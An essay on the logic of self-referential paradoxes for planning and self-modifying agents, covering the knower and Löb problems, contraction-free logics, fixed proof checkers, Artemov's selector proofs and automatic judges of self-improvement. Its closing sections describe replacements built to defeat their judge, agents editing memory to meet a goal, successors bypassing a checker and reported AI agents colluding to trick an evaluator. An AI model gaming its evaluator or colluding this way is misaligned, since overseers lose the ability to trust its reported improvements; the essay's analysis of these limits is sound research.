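An agent that plans ahead reasons about its knowledge, future beliefs and goals. Knowledge, belief and goals each have their own version of the liar paradox, and each version relies on contraction. These paradoxes arise even though knowledge and belief are weaker than truth, in that an agent can be ignorant of some truths and mistaken about others.

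### The knower paradox

K(A) means "the agent knows A", and k is a sentence equivalent to ¬K(k), "the agent does not know this". Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, reached the knower paradox from the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces a test on a day the pupils won't know beforehand. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test* (2014) treats the knower as a surprise examination with no days, where the announcement is just "You do not know this".

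A shorter form of Montague's 1963 theorem about what is knowable needs only two principles: whatever the agent knows is true (K(A) ⊢ A), and the agent knows whatever the logic proves (from ⊢ A infer ⊢ K(A)).

1. K(k) ⊢ k. Whatever the agent knows is true.
2. K(k) ⊢ ¬K(k). By the construction of k.
3. K(k), K(k) ⊢ ⊥. A sentence and its negation give absurdity.
4. K(k) ⊢ ⊥. Contraction of K(k).
5. ⊢ ¬K(k). Negation introduction.
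6. ⊢ k. By the construction of k.
7. ⊢ K(k). The agent knows whatever the logic proves.
8. ⊢ ⊥. Cut, from lines 7 and 4.

Kaplan and Montague's own version assumes that the agent knows each instance of "if I know A, then A", rather than that it knows every theorem. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) discusses one remedy, which is to keep the principle that knowledge is true but weaken the assumption that the agent knows this principle. This also requires dropping the rule behind line 7. That is a serious loss for a self-modifying agent, which would like to rely on "if I know A, then A" when it assesses a copy of itself.

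*A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) keeps the rule and uses a truth predicate to express the other principle as "if the agent knows A, then A is true". This blocks line 1 only if k can't be inferred from "k is true", so the solution restricts inferences about truth instead of knowledge.

### An agent that believes everything

Belief doesn't have to be true, so line 1 has no counterpart for it. Richmond Thomason found a similar result anyway, in *A note on syntactical treatments of modality* (1980). Write B(A) for "the agent believes A", and suppose that:

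- the agent believes the theorems of logic and arithmetic, and whatever follows from its beliefs;
- if it believes A, it believes that it believes A (positive introspection);
- it believes of each of its beliefs that it is true: B(B(A) → A).

Let b be equivalent to ¬B(b). Halbach gives a proof that runs roughly as follows:

1. B(b) → b ⊢ b. Given the premise, B(b) leads to b, and so to ¬B(b). Therefore ¬B(b), which is b.
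2. ⊢ B(b). The agent believes the premise of line 1, so it believes what follows.
3. ⊢ B(B(b)). Positive introspection.
4. ⊢ B(¬B(b)). From line 2, because b implies ¬B(b).
5. ⊢ B(⊥). From lines 3 and 4.

Line 1 uses B(b) twice, once to obtain b and once to contradict ¬B(b), so it needs contraction. The theory that describes the agent may still be consistent, but the agent now believes every sentence, including "it is safe to open all the gates".

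### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that these problems affect most of the logics that game theorists and computer scientists use for knowledge and belief. Löb's proof works for any operator that obeys the three derivability conditions. For belief, these are that the agent believes every theorem, that its beliefs are closed under modus ponens, and positive introspection. An agent that meets them and can form Löb's sentence satisfies

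B(B(A) → A) → B(A).

| Logic | What it adds to the first two conditions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| S4, Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge | knowledge is true; positive introspection | the agent knows every sentence |
| S5, the most common logic of knowledge | knowledge is true; if the agent doesn't know A, it knows that it doesn't | positive introspection follows, and the agent knows every sentence |
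| KD45, the most common logic of belief | beliefs are consistent; both kinds of introspection | the agent believes a contradiction, which the logic also denies |
| Kraus and Lehmann's logic of both | S5 for knowledge; consistent beliefs; the agent knows what it believes | both of the failures above |

In S5, for example, "if the agent knows A, then A" is an axiom, so the agent knows it. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows A, whatever A is. In KD45, the axiom that beliefs are consistent amounts to B(⊥) → ⊥. The agent believes this axiom, so by Löb's theorem it also believes ⊥.

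Ahrenbach's remedy is to give up introspection. In his main system, knowledge is true and implies belief, beliefs are consistent, and the agent knows every theorem. A further axiom, Reasonable Belief, requires that an agent that believes A does not also believe that it doesn't know A:

B(A) → ¬B(¬K(A)).

He rejects the stronger axiom B(A) → B(K(A)) because it would restore positive introspection. A second system replaces Reasonable Belief with the weaker Supported Belief, B(A) → ¬K(¬K(A)).

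Ahrenbach calls both systems "Löb safe" because the belief operator lacks positive introspection in a small model. But the knower derivation uses only two other principles, and both systems keep them. Both therefore prove ⊥ when k is in the language, and Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must admit self-referential sentences. His definition of safety doesn't account for this because it concerns only whether Löb's theorem is derivable.

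A contradiction remains if we drop the rule that the agent knows every theorem but keep the rule that it believes every theorem. Lines 1 to 6 of the knower derivation still prove both k and ¬K(k), so the agent believes both. But by Reasonable Belief, an agent that believes k does not believe ¬K(k), so the agent both believes ¬K(k) and does not believe it. This particular argument does not apply to Supported Belief.

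Once belief is separated from knowledge, consistent belief without introspection can coexist with sentences that refer to themselves only inside the belief operator B. This can be shown by reading B(A) as "A holds tomorrow", in an endless series of days. Theorems hold tomorrow, and tomorrow's facts are consistent and closed under modus ponens. Introspection fails because what holds tomorrow need not hold the day after. The sentence b is true on alternate days, and other sentences of this kind also get values because each day's value depends only on later days.

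This approach has two limits. B meets three of the four conditions in McGee's theorem, so the theory becomes ω-inconsistent if the language includes arithmetic and the agent believes a generalisation whenever it believes every instance. The agent also can't adopt the general belief that its beliefs are true. If B(B(A) → A) were an axiom for every A, B(b) would be a theorem, the agent would believe that theorem, and Thomason's argument would apply even without introspection. Ahrenbach's agent avoids Löb's theorem but still lacks the trust that a parent needs.

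### Can a designer exclude the sentences?

A defender of the standard logics could answer that K and B are operators, which attach directly to sentences as "not" does, and that the language has no names for sentences, so k can't be written in it. Ahrenbach replies that game theorists already use self-reference when they define A as common knowledge if A holds and everyone knows that A is common knowledge. But that definition never negates the notion it defines. A logic can allow such definitions while excluding k and Löb's sentence, so the example doesn't show that an agent needs those sentences.

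*Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (Grim 1993) shows that the defence depends less on the grammar of K than on whether the language can encode its own sentences. An operator with the knower's principles is consistent if it acts on sentences directly, since erasing it everywhere leaves no contradiction. Grim then lets some sentences serve as codes for others and adds the means to describe diagonalisation. The paradox returns for an operator that acts on the codes, even though it still attaches to sentences. An agent that inspects its own memory needs a language with this ability to encode sentences.

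Perlis (1988), in *Languages with self-reference II*, likewise found modal logics "on no firmer ground" once they have the same powers of self-reference. He also gives a good reason for wanting these powers: an intelligent reasoner should be able to represent the possibility that it has a false belief. Suppose a cautious agent believes "at least one of my beliefs is false". If any of its other beliefs is false, this one is true. If all the others are true, this one is true exactly when it is false, so the agent has a liar sentence among its beliefs even though the wording is ordinary.

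### What dropping contraction rescues

Without contraction, the standard logics become consistent with k and b. Suppose that the agent can't tell whether a gate is locked. Each sentence has one Łukasiewicz value in the situation where the gate is locked and one in the situation where it isn't. Let K(A), "the agent knows A", have the lower of A's two values in both situations. "The gate is locked" has the values 1 and 0, so K("the gate is locked") has the value 0 in both, and the agent doesn't know that the gate is locked. The value of k must equal 1 minus itself in both situations, so it is ½.

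Every axiom of S5 has the value 1 in this model, and the rules of S5 preserve that value. If B works the same way, the axioms of KD45 and the principle B(B(A) → A) also have the value 1. Other self-referential sentences built from these operators have values too, by the fixed-point argument used for the liar. An agent with a contraction-free logic can therefore know that whatever it knows is true, believe that its own beliefs are accurate, and have full introspection. None of the classical remedies allows all of this.

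However, introspection has to be added as an axiom, because the textbook K4 rule would bring contraction back, as it does for provability. Halbach assumes classical logic, but Nicolai and colleagues show that affine logic with naive truth and the K4 rule proves Löb's principle in full. Their system remains consistent because it allows an agent that believes everything. Adding the axiom that beliefs are consistent would make it inconsistent, as KD45 is with self-reference.

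The more serious difficulty is that the model gives "the agent believes b" the value ½, which does not fit an agent that stores its beliefs as a list of sentences. In such an agent, b is either on the list or not, and checking the list is a calculation. "b is on the list" is then a fact about codes that an argument can use any number of times, for the same reason that arithmetic tends to admit □-contraction. This restores contraction for B(b), and Thomason's argument works again. The model therefore avoids the paradox for belief in some idealised sense, but not for belief as a record that the agent can look up. I think this rules out most of the agents anyone would want the logic for.

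### A battery charge and a locked door

The resource reading of contraction-free logic suits actions much better than it suits beliefs. Suppose that an inspection robot is in its shed with two battery charges. It has to inspect a gate and come home, and each trip uses one charge. Write Shed and Gate for the robot's position, C for one charge and Report for a finished report. The plan is a proof in linear logic:

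1. Shed, C ⊢ Gate. The robot drives to the gate.
2. Gate ⊢ Gate ⊗ Report. It inspects the gate and stays there.
3. Gate, C ⊢ Shed. It drives home.
4. Shed, C, C ⊢ Shed ⊗ Report. Cut joins the three actions.

With only one C on the left, line 4 has no proof. Contraction would make it provable, but a robot following that proof as a plan would run out of power at the gate. Using up the premise Shed is also correct, because the robot has left the shed. Masseron, Tollu and Vauzeilles developed this reading of proofs as plans in the early 1990s. One attraction of this reading is that the rule for an action has to include only what the action needs and changes, and everything else carries over.

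Now let D be "the shed door is locked". The robot uses D to conclude that it can leave its tools behind, and needs D again to answer an operator's question about the door. If D is an ordinary premise, the first use removes it, even though the door is still locked. The designer can make every rule that uses D also return it, which works but has to be done for each fact. She can instead mark D as reusable with the exponential, !D, but then the robot can still use D after someone unlocks the door. Only a dated fact, such as "the door was locked at noon", is safe to mark in this way.

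Marking has a worse consequence for beliefs about knowledge or truth. The principles for K already resemble two of the exponential's three rules: "whatever the agent knows is true" is the rule of use, and "the agent knows every theorem" is a case of promotion. If the designer adds reuse, sensibly enough, because knowledge isn't used up in reasoning, line 4 of the knower derivation becomes valid again, and the sentence k is then the liar sentence for reusable truth.

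If the logic has no device for reusing premises, the agent has to count how many times it uses each one. This is little trouble for settled beliefs, which the agent can store as axioms and reuse freely. It is more trouble for suppositions, which make up most of planning. For example, the parent might ask what would follow if everything its successor believes about the gates were true, and apply this supposition to nine gates. The result then depends on nine copies of the supposition. If the supposition has the value 0.9, each copy falls short of 1 by 0.1, so the total shortfall is 0.9, and the logic guarantees a value of only 0.1 for the combined conclusion.

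One compromise is to mark only dated sentences that don't mention knowledge, belief or truth. This is consistent in the model above, where such sentences have only the values 0 and 1. But the agent must still count how often it uses each premise when it reasons about minds, including its own, which is where it wanted to reason freely. A finer rule would have to distinguish harmless sentences about belief from paradoxical ones. The cautious belief about one's own errors shows that this difference can depend on facts the agent doesn't know.

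### A goal that it not be achieved

Goals raise the same paradox without any sentence about truth. Let S(g) mean that goal g is achieved, and suppose that a goal is achieved exactly when its content holds. Suppose also that an agent's only goal, g, is that g is not achieved. The liar derivation then works with S(g) in place of Tr(λ). If the goal is achieved, its content holds, so it is not achieved. Contracting the two uses of S(g) gives ⊢ ¬S(g), which is the goal's content, so the goal is achieved.

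The goal "if this goal is achieved, all the gates are open" produces Curry's version of the paradox, in which the agent proves that all the gates are open even though they may well be shut.

No sensible designer would choose such a goal, but two goals that look sensible can create the same problem together. In *Paradoxical Desires*, Jerzak (2018) imagines Mal, who most wants Ben not to get what he most wants, and Ben, who most wants Mal to get what she most wants. Mal's desire is satisfied if and only if Ben's isn't, and Ben's is satisfied if and only if Mal's is. Either desire would be harmless if paired with a different one, so inspecting one agent's goals wouldn't reveal the problem.

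Jerzak defends the claim that Mal and Ben really have these desires by pointing to Mal's behaviour. She swats away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications, and she would do the same if he wanted something else. Only a desire about Ben's desires predicts all this. It would also be strange for Mal to lose her desire when Ben comes to have his, since nothing about her has changed.

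One could also deny that a desire is satisfied exactly when its content holds. Someone who wants a beer and drinks a poisoned one may not have got what he wanted, since he evidently also had a stronger desire, for a beer that wouldn't kill him. Jerzak therefore limits the principle to a person's strongest desire, whose content includes everything else he wants.

Jerzak prefers to change the logic. He follows Hartry Field's theory of truth, in which some claims are indeterminate, and gives up negation introduction and conditional proof. He favours this logic partly because the liar and the desire paradoxes fail at the same step in it, whereas a classical logician has to explain truth and satisfaction separately. That argument supports a ban on contraction equally well, since contraction is then the faulty step in both. The contraction-free logician also keeps conditional proof, which a planning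 agent would find useful. In Łukasiewicz's logic Mal's and Ben's desires are each satisfied to degree ½.

Other philosophers would treat such desires differently:

- Pruss (2009) suggests that a liar-like desire is a real desire without content, and so is neither satisfied nor unsatisfied.
- Wall (2012), in *A Moorean paradox of desire*, argues that it is irrational to want to have a frustrated desire, much as it is irrational to believe "it is raining and I do not believe that it is raining". This gives a designer a reason to reject some goals, though not Mal's or Ben's.
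- Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, considers someone who wants to be badly off, on the theory that people are well off when they get what they want. He lets satisfaction come in degrees, which resembles the fractional values but leaves logic alone.

Dropping contraction clearly helps here if an agent acts only on proofs. In classical logic, the agent can prove that every act achieves g, so it might do anything. Without contraction, g yields no such proof, and the agent takes its default act. An ordinary program may never encounter the paradox, because it takes time to update. If it records each second whether its goal was unachieved a second earlier, the record alternates forever between yes and no.

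### Goals about later beliefs

Suppose instead that the agent's goal h is that it never come to believe that h is achieved. This resembles Thomason's sentence b, but it need not lead to a contradiction. If the agent never forms the belief, it achieves h but misses a truth, and if it does form the belief, it fails and believes something false. *Mind and Paradox* concludes from the sentence "No one believes this" that no cognitive system can hold all and only truths. Changing the logic doesn't help, because whether the agent has the belief depends on what is in its memory. An agent that acts only after proving success, and believes what it proves, can't reliably pursue h, since it can achieve h only if it never believes it has.

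Some useful goals have this form. A guard robot may need to patrol on one day from Monday to Friday without foreseeing which, in case an intruder reads its memory. It can throw a die each morning to decide whether to patrol, which works unless the patrol is left until Friday. The pupils' reasoning about the surprise examination seems to show that the goal is impossible. If the robot hasn't patrolled by Thursday night, it will foresee a patrol on Friday, which rules out Friday, then Thursday, and so on back to Monday. But this reasoning assumes that the robot will go on believing that it will succeed, and on that Thursday night it would have reason to doubt it.

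A goal can also go wrong without any paradox. An agent that wants to believe tomorrow that the gate is safe can either repair the gate or edit its own memory. Both acts achieve the goal as stated, and no rule about premises distinguishes them.

### A proposal to make agents safe by rationing inference

One forum post proposes using light linear logic to make agents safe without specifying human values. Each inference and action would consume computation, information or time, and the agent could not take an action until it had used resources to criticise it. The post reports a twelvefold reduction in safety violations compared with unconstrained optimisation, but relies mainly on theorems for its argument.

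| Stated theorem | Status |
|---|---|
| Proofs in light linear logic normalise in polynomial time | Girard's result, for proofs of a fixed depth |
| An agent with finite resources R can do at most R harm | not proved |
| An agent can't feasibly build a "mesa-optimizer" | not proved, and false as stated |
| No action runs without criticism | true by definition |
| Fewer resources mean fewer provable actions | true with weakening, if "fewer" allows "equally many"; not true in linear logic generally |
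| Equal allocation of resources minimises the worst failures | stated without proof |

The proof of the harm bound assumes that an act's harm is at most some increasing function f of the resources it uses, and that the separate bounds add up to no more than f of the total resources used. The second assumption fails for some increasing functions. If f is the square root, two acts that use 1 unit each can do a total harm of 2, while f of the total is about 1.4. Even when the second assumption holds, the bound is f(R), not R. Opening every gate in a storm may take very little power, so f(R) could be enormous.

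The term "mesa-optimizer" usually means a learned system that itself optimises for some goal, but the post defines it as a new agent whose resource description is at least some fixed multiple of the size of its parent's. Its proof relies on the claim that self-modification needs an exponentially growing depth of nested operators, which the post doesn't derive. But a program can copy its own description and pad it to any fixed multiple of its length in polynomial time, and light linear logic can represent every polynomial-time function. Restricting an agent to light linear logic therefore doesn't prevent it from building a larger successor.

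The theorem about fewer resources needs the weakening rule because linear logic doesn't allow unused premises. Without the rule, one can prove A from A alone but not from A and B together, so removing B makes a new proof available. The theorem holds with weakening, but it doesn't show that having fewer resources makes the agent safer. Closing a gate also takes power, and an agent that runs short may lose the proof for closing it, even when that would keep the town from flooding. The criticism rule has a similar gap. It makes the agent spend resources examining an act, but the agent needs a standard of harm to do so, and supplying one brings back the question of values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

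## Whether an agent must prove its own soundness before it modifies itself

The Löbian obstacle stops an agent only if the agent needs a proof that its own reasoning is sound. People and ordinary programs manage without such a proof. Whether a self-modifying agent can too depends on how many irreversible changes it makes, and on whether the part that judges those changes ever changes itself.

### A million irreversible changes

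The case for demanding proof is that small risks add up over many changes. Suppose an agent will make a million irreversible changes to itself, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63 per cent. If the risk per change is one in a billion, the total falls to about 0.1 per cent. Tests can hardly establish that a change is that safe, since it would take several billion trials without a failure. A proof covers every case, so if the axioms are true and the hardware works, the risk doesn't build up from one change to the next.

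Critics answer that engineers already verify programs without running into Löb's theorem. No method can verify every program, but an agent can choose successors that are easy to verify. An agent that controls a dam, for example, could group the dam's possible states into finitely many classes and list every move between classes that the successor might cause. If no series of listed moves leads to a flood, the successor is safe. Many changes are even easier to verify. To replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one, the agent only has to prove that both give the same output, and that proof doesn't depend on whether the agent's other theorems are true.

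Defenders of the proof-based approach accept this, but they point out that such methods follow a program in detail. If the successor will design its own successor by methods the parent doesn't know, the parent has no details to follow, so it needs the reflection principle. The defenders seem right about that case, but it arises only if the parent leaves open how later versions will judge their actions.

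### Trust as a belief about the world

Another objection is that the obstacle comes from confusing logic with its application. Soundness is a relation between a logic's sentences and the facts, and no rule for manipulating symbols can guarantee it. An agent that opens a gate after proving Safe(b) already assumes that what it proves about the dam is true. On this view, it should trust any proof in the same logic equally, whoever found it, so a successor's proofs need no special justification.

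This works for a proof that the agent has in front of it. But an agent that builds a successor has to accept proofs it hasn't seen, so its rule of action must include its confidence in them. Call its logic L, and suppose the rule lets it build any program that acts only on proofs in L. It can then build a successor of that kind, but the successor can't build another on the same grounds, because L doesn't prove that L is sound. If the successor instead has the parent's broader rule, it acts on L together with the belief that L is sound, and the parent's belief, which covers only L, doesn't justify building it. The extra belief therefore supports only one generation of successors, like one step in the descending series of systems.

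An agent can act on its own proofs without endorsing the logic it relies on, just as people ride bicycles without being able to explain how. A critic can therefore reply that the belief need not be explicit. But approving a successor is an explicit decision about a design, and an unstated belief affects that decision only if the agent's program uses it.

### A checker that stays fixed

A designer can build the belief into the machine instead. For example, a fixed checker could control the dam's motors and carry out an act b only if it receives a proof in T of Safe(b). The agent may rewrite all of its code except the checker, without proving anything about the rewrite. If the theorems of T are true, the town stays dry, because every command to the motors passes through the checker, whichever version of the agent sends it. The agent never has to prove that T is sound, and the line of successors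 need not end. An agent that searches for mathematical proofs can work the same way, rewriting its whole search procedure while Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, still verifies the results.

A fixed checker protects only against the harms its test describes, and only if no successor finds a way to reach the motors that bypasses it. It also can't make the agent achieve anything. If the task is to press a button some day, each version can hand over control to the next, and the button may never be pressed.

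The agent can't easily improve the checker either. It may install a faster one if T proves that the new checker accepts exactly the same proofs. But adding an axiom to T, so that more acts become provably safe, requires trust that T doesn't justify. This limit may not matter at the dam, since ZFC is far stronger than anything a model of water and gates is likely to need. It matters more for an agent whose purpose is to find better ways of reasoning.

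### Arithmetics that prove their own consistency

Some logicians have looked for systems that can prove at least their own consistency. The simplest method is to redefine "proof". Cheng describes a definition by Mostowski that counts a derivation as a proof only if it doesn't end in a contradiction, so the system can immediately prove that no contradiction has a proof. But this definition violates D2, the condition that lets one combine a proof of A with a proof of "if A then B" to get a proof of B. It also doesn't protect against inconsistency, because an inconsistent system still proves that opening all the gates is safe.

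Dan Willard instead gives up some mathematics. In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, Willard (2018) adds an axiom that refers to itself: "0 = 1 has no proof from the other axioms together with this one." Adding such an axiom to ordinary arithmetic makes the system inconsistent, like the system BAD from the discussion of paraconsistent agents. Willard found that the axiom is harmless in systems that can't prove certain operations total (defined for every input). The operations in question depend on the form of proof.

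| Form of proof | What the system can prove total | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proofs, with modus ponens | none of the three basic operations | adding 1, addition and multiplication |
| Semantic tableaux, without modus ponens | adding 1, and addition | multiplication |

A semantic tableau proves a sentence by finding a contradiction in each way the sentence could be false. Roughly, a system that proves every number has a successor can't prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs. Willard credits this limit to combined work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay, Edward Nelson, and Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris.

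A system without total multiplication can still prove that 7 × 8 = 56, because it treats multiplication as a relation between three numbers, which it can check by division. But it can't prove that every two numbers have a product. This mainly affects very large numbers. Squaring 2 a hundred times gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, so with multiplication there is a short proof that this number exists. Reaching it from 1 by doubling takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Willard argues that practical problems don't require short proofs about such numbers. He also shows that his systems can prove versions of all of ordinary arithmetic's Π₁ theorems, which say that something a computer can check holds in every case, such as "no day in this schedule ever brings a flood".

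The exception is narrow. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that it disappears for tableau proofs if one assumes that multiplication is total. It also describes an axiom system that can have a true axiom about its own consistency for Herbrand proofs, a restricted form of proof, but no consistent extension of that system can prove its own consistency for tableau proofs. Tableau proofs can be exponentially shorter than Herbrand proofs, so the result depends on how short the form of proof allows proofs to be.

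An agent at the dam could do without multiplication, since it could still number the days and add water levels, but it would be harder to do without modus ponens. An agent that stores theorems and combines them later uses ordinary proofs, which a consistency statement about tableaux doesn't cover. Consistency is also weaker than soundness. In the upward series of systems, consistency was enough for trust in "every ℓ" claims, because a false claim would contradict a calculated counterexample. But deriving a contradiction from the two takes modus ponens or cut, so consistency for tableaux doesn't by itself justify even this limited trust.

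### A separate proof for each derivation

Sergei Artemov leaves arithmetic unchanged but changes what counts as a consistency proof. Artemov (2020), in *The Provability of Consistency*, treats the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard form of first-order arithmetic, as an infinite series of claims, one for each derivation D, that D contains no contradiction. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, defines a proof of such a series as a selector together with a proof in PA that the selector always succeeds. The selector is a program that takes any D and produces a proof in PA of the claim about D.

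The selector uses a way round Tarski's theorem. PA can't define truth for all its sentences, but for each n it can define truth for sentences of rank n, where the rank counts alternations of "some" and "every". Given D, the selector does the following:

1. It finds an n high enough for every formula in D.
2. It proves that each axiom in D is true by the definition for rank n, and that each rule in D leads from truths to truths.
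3. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, and concludes that 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

Longer derivations may need a higher n, and so a different definition of truth. A single definition that worked for all derivations would let PA prove its own consistency in the usual sense, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Artemov's result does not refute that theorem, because the two concern different statements:

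- PA proves: for every D, PA proves that D contains no contradiction.
- PA does not prove: for every D, D contains no contradiction.

To get from the statement PA proves to the one it doesn't, we have to delete the inner "PA proves", which requires the reflection principle. Artemov accepts that PA can't prove the usual consistency formula, but he denies that the formula expresses what David Hilbert meant by consistency, because in nonstandard models it also covers "derivations" of infinite length.

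Two further facts count against using a selector proof as grounds for trust. First, Artemov describes a much simpler selector. If D contains a contradiction, the selector derives from it that D contains none; otherwise, it verifies this by calculation. PA proves that this selector always succeeds too. Artemov doesn't accept it as a consistency proof, because its output would be worthless if D did contain a contradiction, but he grants that distinguishing it from his own selector takes informal judgement. Second, his own method works for every theory that extends PA, even an inconsistent one, so an agent using BAD would also have a selector proof of its own consistency. Artemov acknowledges that the value of the proof depends on how far one already trusts the theory.

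For a parent that wants to approve a successor, the matching claim is trivially true: whenever the successor has a proof of Safe(b) in PA, PA proves Safe(b). This lets the parent accept each proof as it arrives, which it could do anyway, but it doesn't let the parent approve all the successor's acts in advance. Weaver's agent could go further, because its rule of action allows an act when the claim that permits it is merely assertible. The trust would then come from the changed rule, not from the selector.

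Even selector proofs cannot establish the consistency of a stronger successor. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus its usual consistency formula. Such a proof would let PA derive □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □⊥, the formula expressing its own inconsistency.

Using the definitions of truth by rank, PA proves for each n that its first n axioms are consistent and, by a similar argument, that whatever those axioms prove about safety is true. A parent with all of PA can therefore approve a successor limited to the first billion axioms without searching through the successor's proofs. That successor can in turn approve only agents with weaker systems, so the sequence of successors must still end.

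### Why a limit on proof length does not help

Real successors search only for proofs up to some length, but by Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, the obstacle still applies to any argument that covers every length limit at once. Let A(k) be a claim about the number k, and let the limit f(k) be a computable function that grows sufficiently faster than log k. If T proves that, for all large k, A(k) holds whenever it has a proof in T of at most f(k) symbols, then T proves that A(k) holds for all large k.

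The proof adapts Löb's sentence. Let L(k) be equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then A(k)", where g(k) also grows faster than log k but stays well below f(k).

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof that short. T can verify it within a somewhat longer proof and go on to derive A(k). If f(k) leaves room for the extra length, A(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, and so A(k) holds by assumption.
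2. Line 1 shows that if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then A(k). That is L(k) itself. T has now proved L(k) for all large k in one proof of fixed length.
3. To prove L(k) for a particular k, T only has to insert the numeral for k, which takes about log k symbols. For large k, the result has fewer than g(k) symbols. So L(k) has a short enough proof, and A(k) follows.

The argument still works under the limit because it is short. Only a limit too small for Löb's proof could block it, and a successor with so small a limit could prove very little.

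The same theorem can also create trust. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A program called DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. To see why, let A(k) be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The program's code guarantees that if A(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then A(k) holds. By the bounded theorem, A(k) is therefore provable for large k, and both copies find the proof and cooperate.

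Critch and colleagues found this result earlier. Duclaux and colleagues derive it for a fully specified proof system and check it in Lean. They also show that no opponent can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates, because the proof system is sound. DupocBot only searches for proofs and never proves that the system is sound. The people who analyse it guarantee soundness from outside, as the designer does with a fixed checker.

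### What a test or a proof can guarantee

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof before it modifies itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 uses tests instead. It tries out modified versions of itself on programming tasks and keeps an archive of earlier versions. An agent that accepts changes based on test results does not need to prove a theorem about its own logic, but the tests may not measure what its designer cares about.

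Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, examine what any automatic judge of this sort can guarantee. The judge is a program that takes the current agent and a proposed replacement and always stops with a verdict. In their simplest case, an agent scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. They prove that no judge can approve all improvements and nothing else. Suppose the current agent scores 0, and the proposed replacement runs the judge on the current agent and itself, then outputs 0 if the judge approves and 1 if it rejects. The judge must then either approve a replacement that scores 0, which is no improvement, or reject one that scores 1, which is an improvement. The proof applies the construction of the program Contrary, from the halting problem, to self-improvement.

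Several natural repairs fail:

- A judge that only has to pick out one improvement from a list of proposals can also fail, because a proposal can depend on which one the judge will pick.
- A judge that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time would yield a perfect judge. Another program could work out the exact chance of approval and approve whenever it is at least one half.
- Hiding the judge's code makes the bad proposal harder to construct, but the proposal still exists.

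Moser and colleagues admit that their basic theorem is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. They regard the replacement that defeats its judge as a formal counterpart of systems that learn to exploit their evaluators. Such exploitation is also a practical concern. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator.

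Either half of the guarantee is easy to get alone. A judge that rejects everything never approves a bad change. A more useful judge requires a proof of improvement. If its proof system is sound, it also approves no bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. This is because showing that a replacement beats an agent that never outputs 1 requires proving that the agent never does, and no sound proof system proves all truths of this kind. Moser and colleagues place the Gödel machine among judges of this second kind. Fallenstein and Soares raise a more severe objection, that the machine has to compare a rewrite with what it would do if left unchanged, which depends on proofs it hasn't yet found. A fixed judge that compares candidates by a test it can carry out doesn't face that difficulty, and someone outside the system can establish that the judge is sound.

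Moser and colleagues recover both halves of the guarantee by restricting the test. The judge runs each of a fixed number of proposals for at most a fixed number of steps and picks one that scores better within that time. The self-referring proposal then fails, because it would have to run the whole judge within a time limit shorter than the judge's own running time. The guarantee covers only the score within the limit, though, and the true score can fall while that score rises. Here is their construction for six tasks:

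| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but slow | Wrong | Score within the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each version trades two slow correct answers for one fast correct answer and one wrong one. The judge approves every change, and the agent ends up with half its original ability. The loss involves no deception or self-reference. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. The agent can then return to version 0 if it has kept a copy. If the changes are irreversible, the longer test must come before each change and allow enough time for the slow answers.
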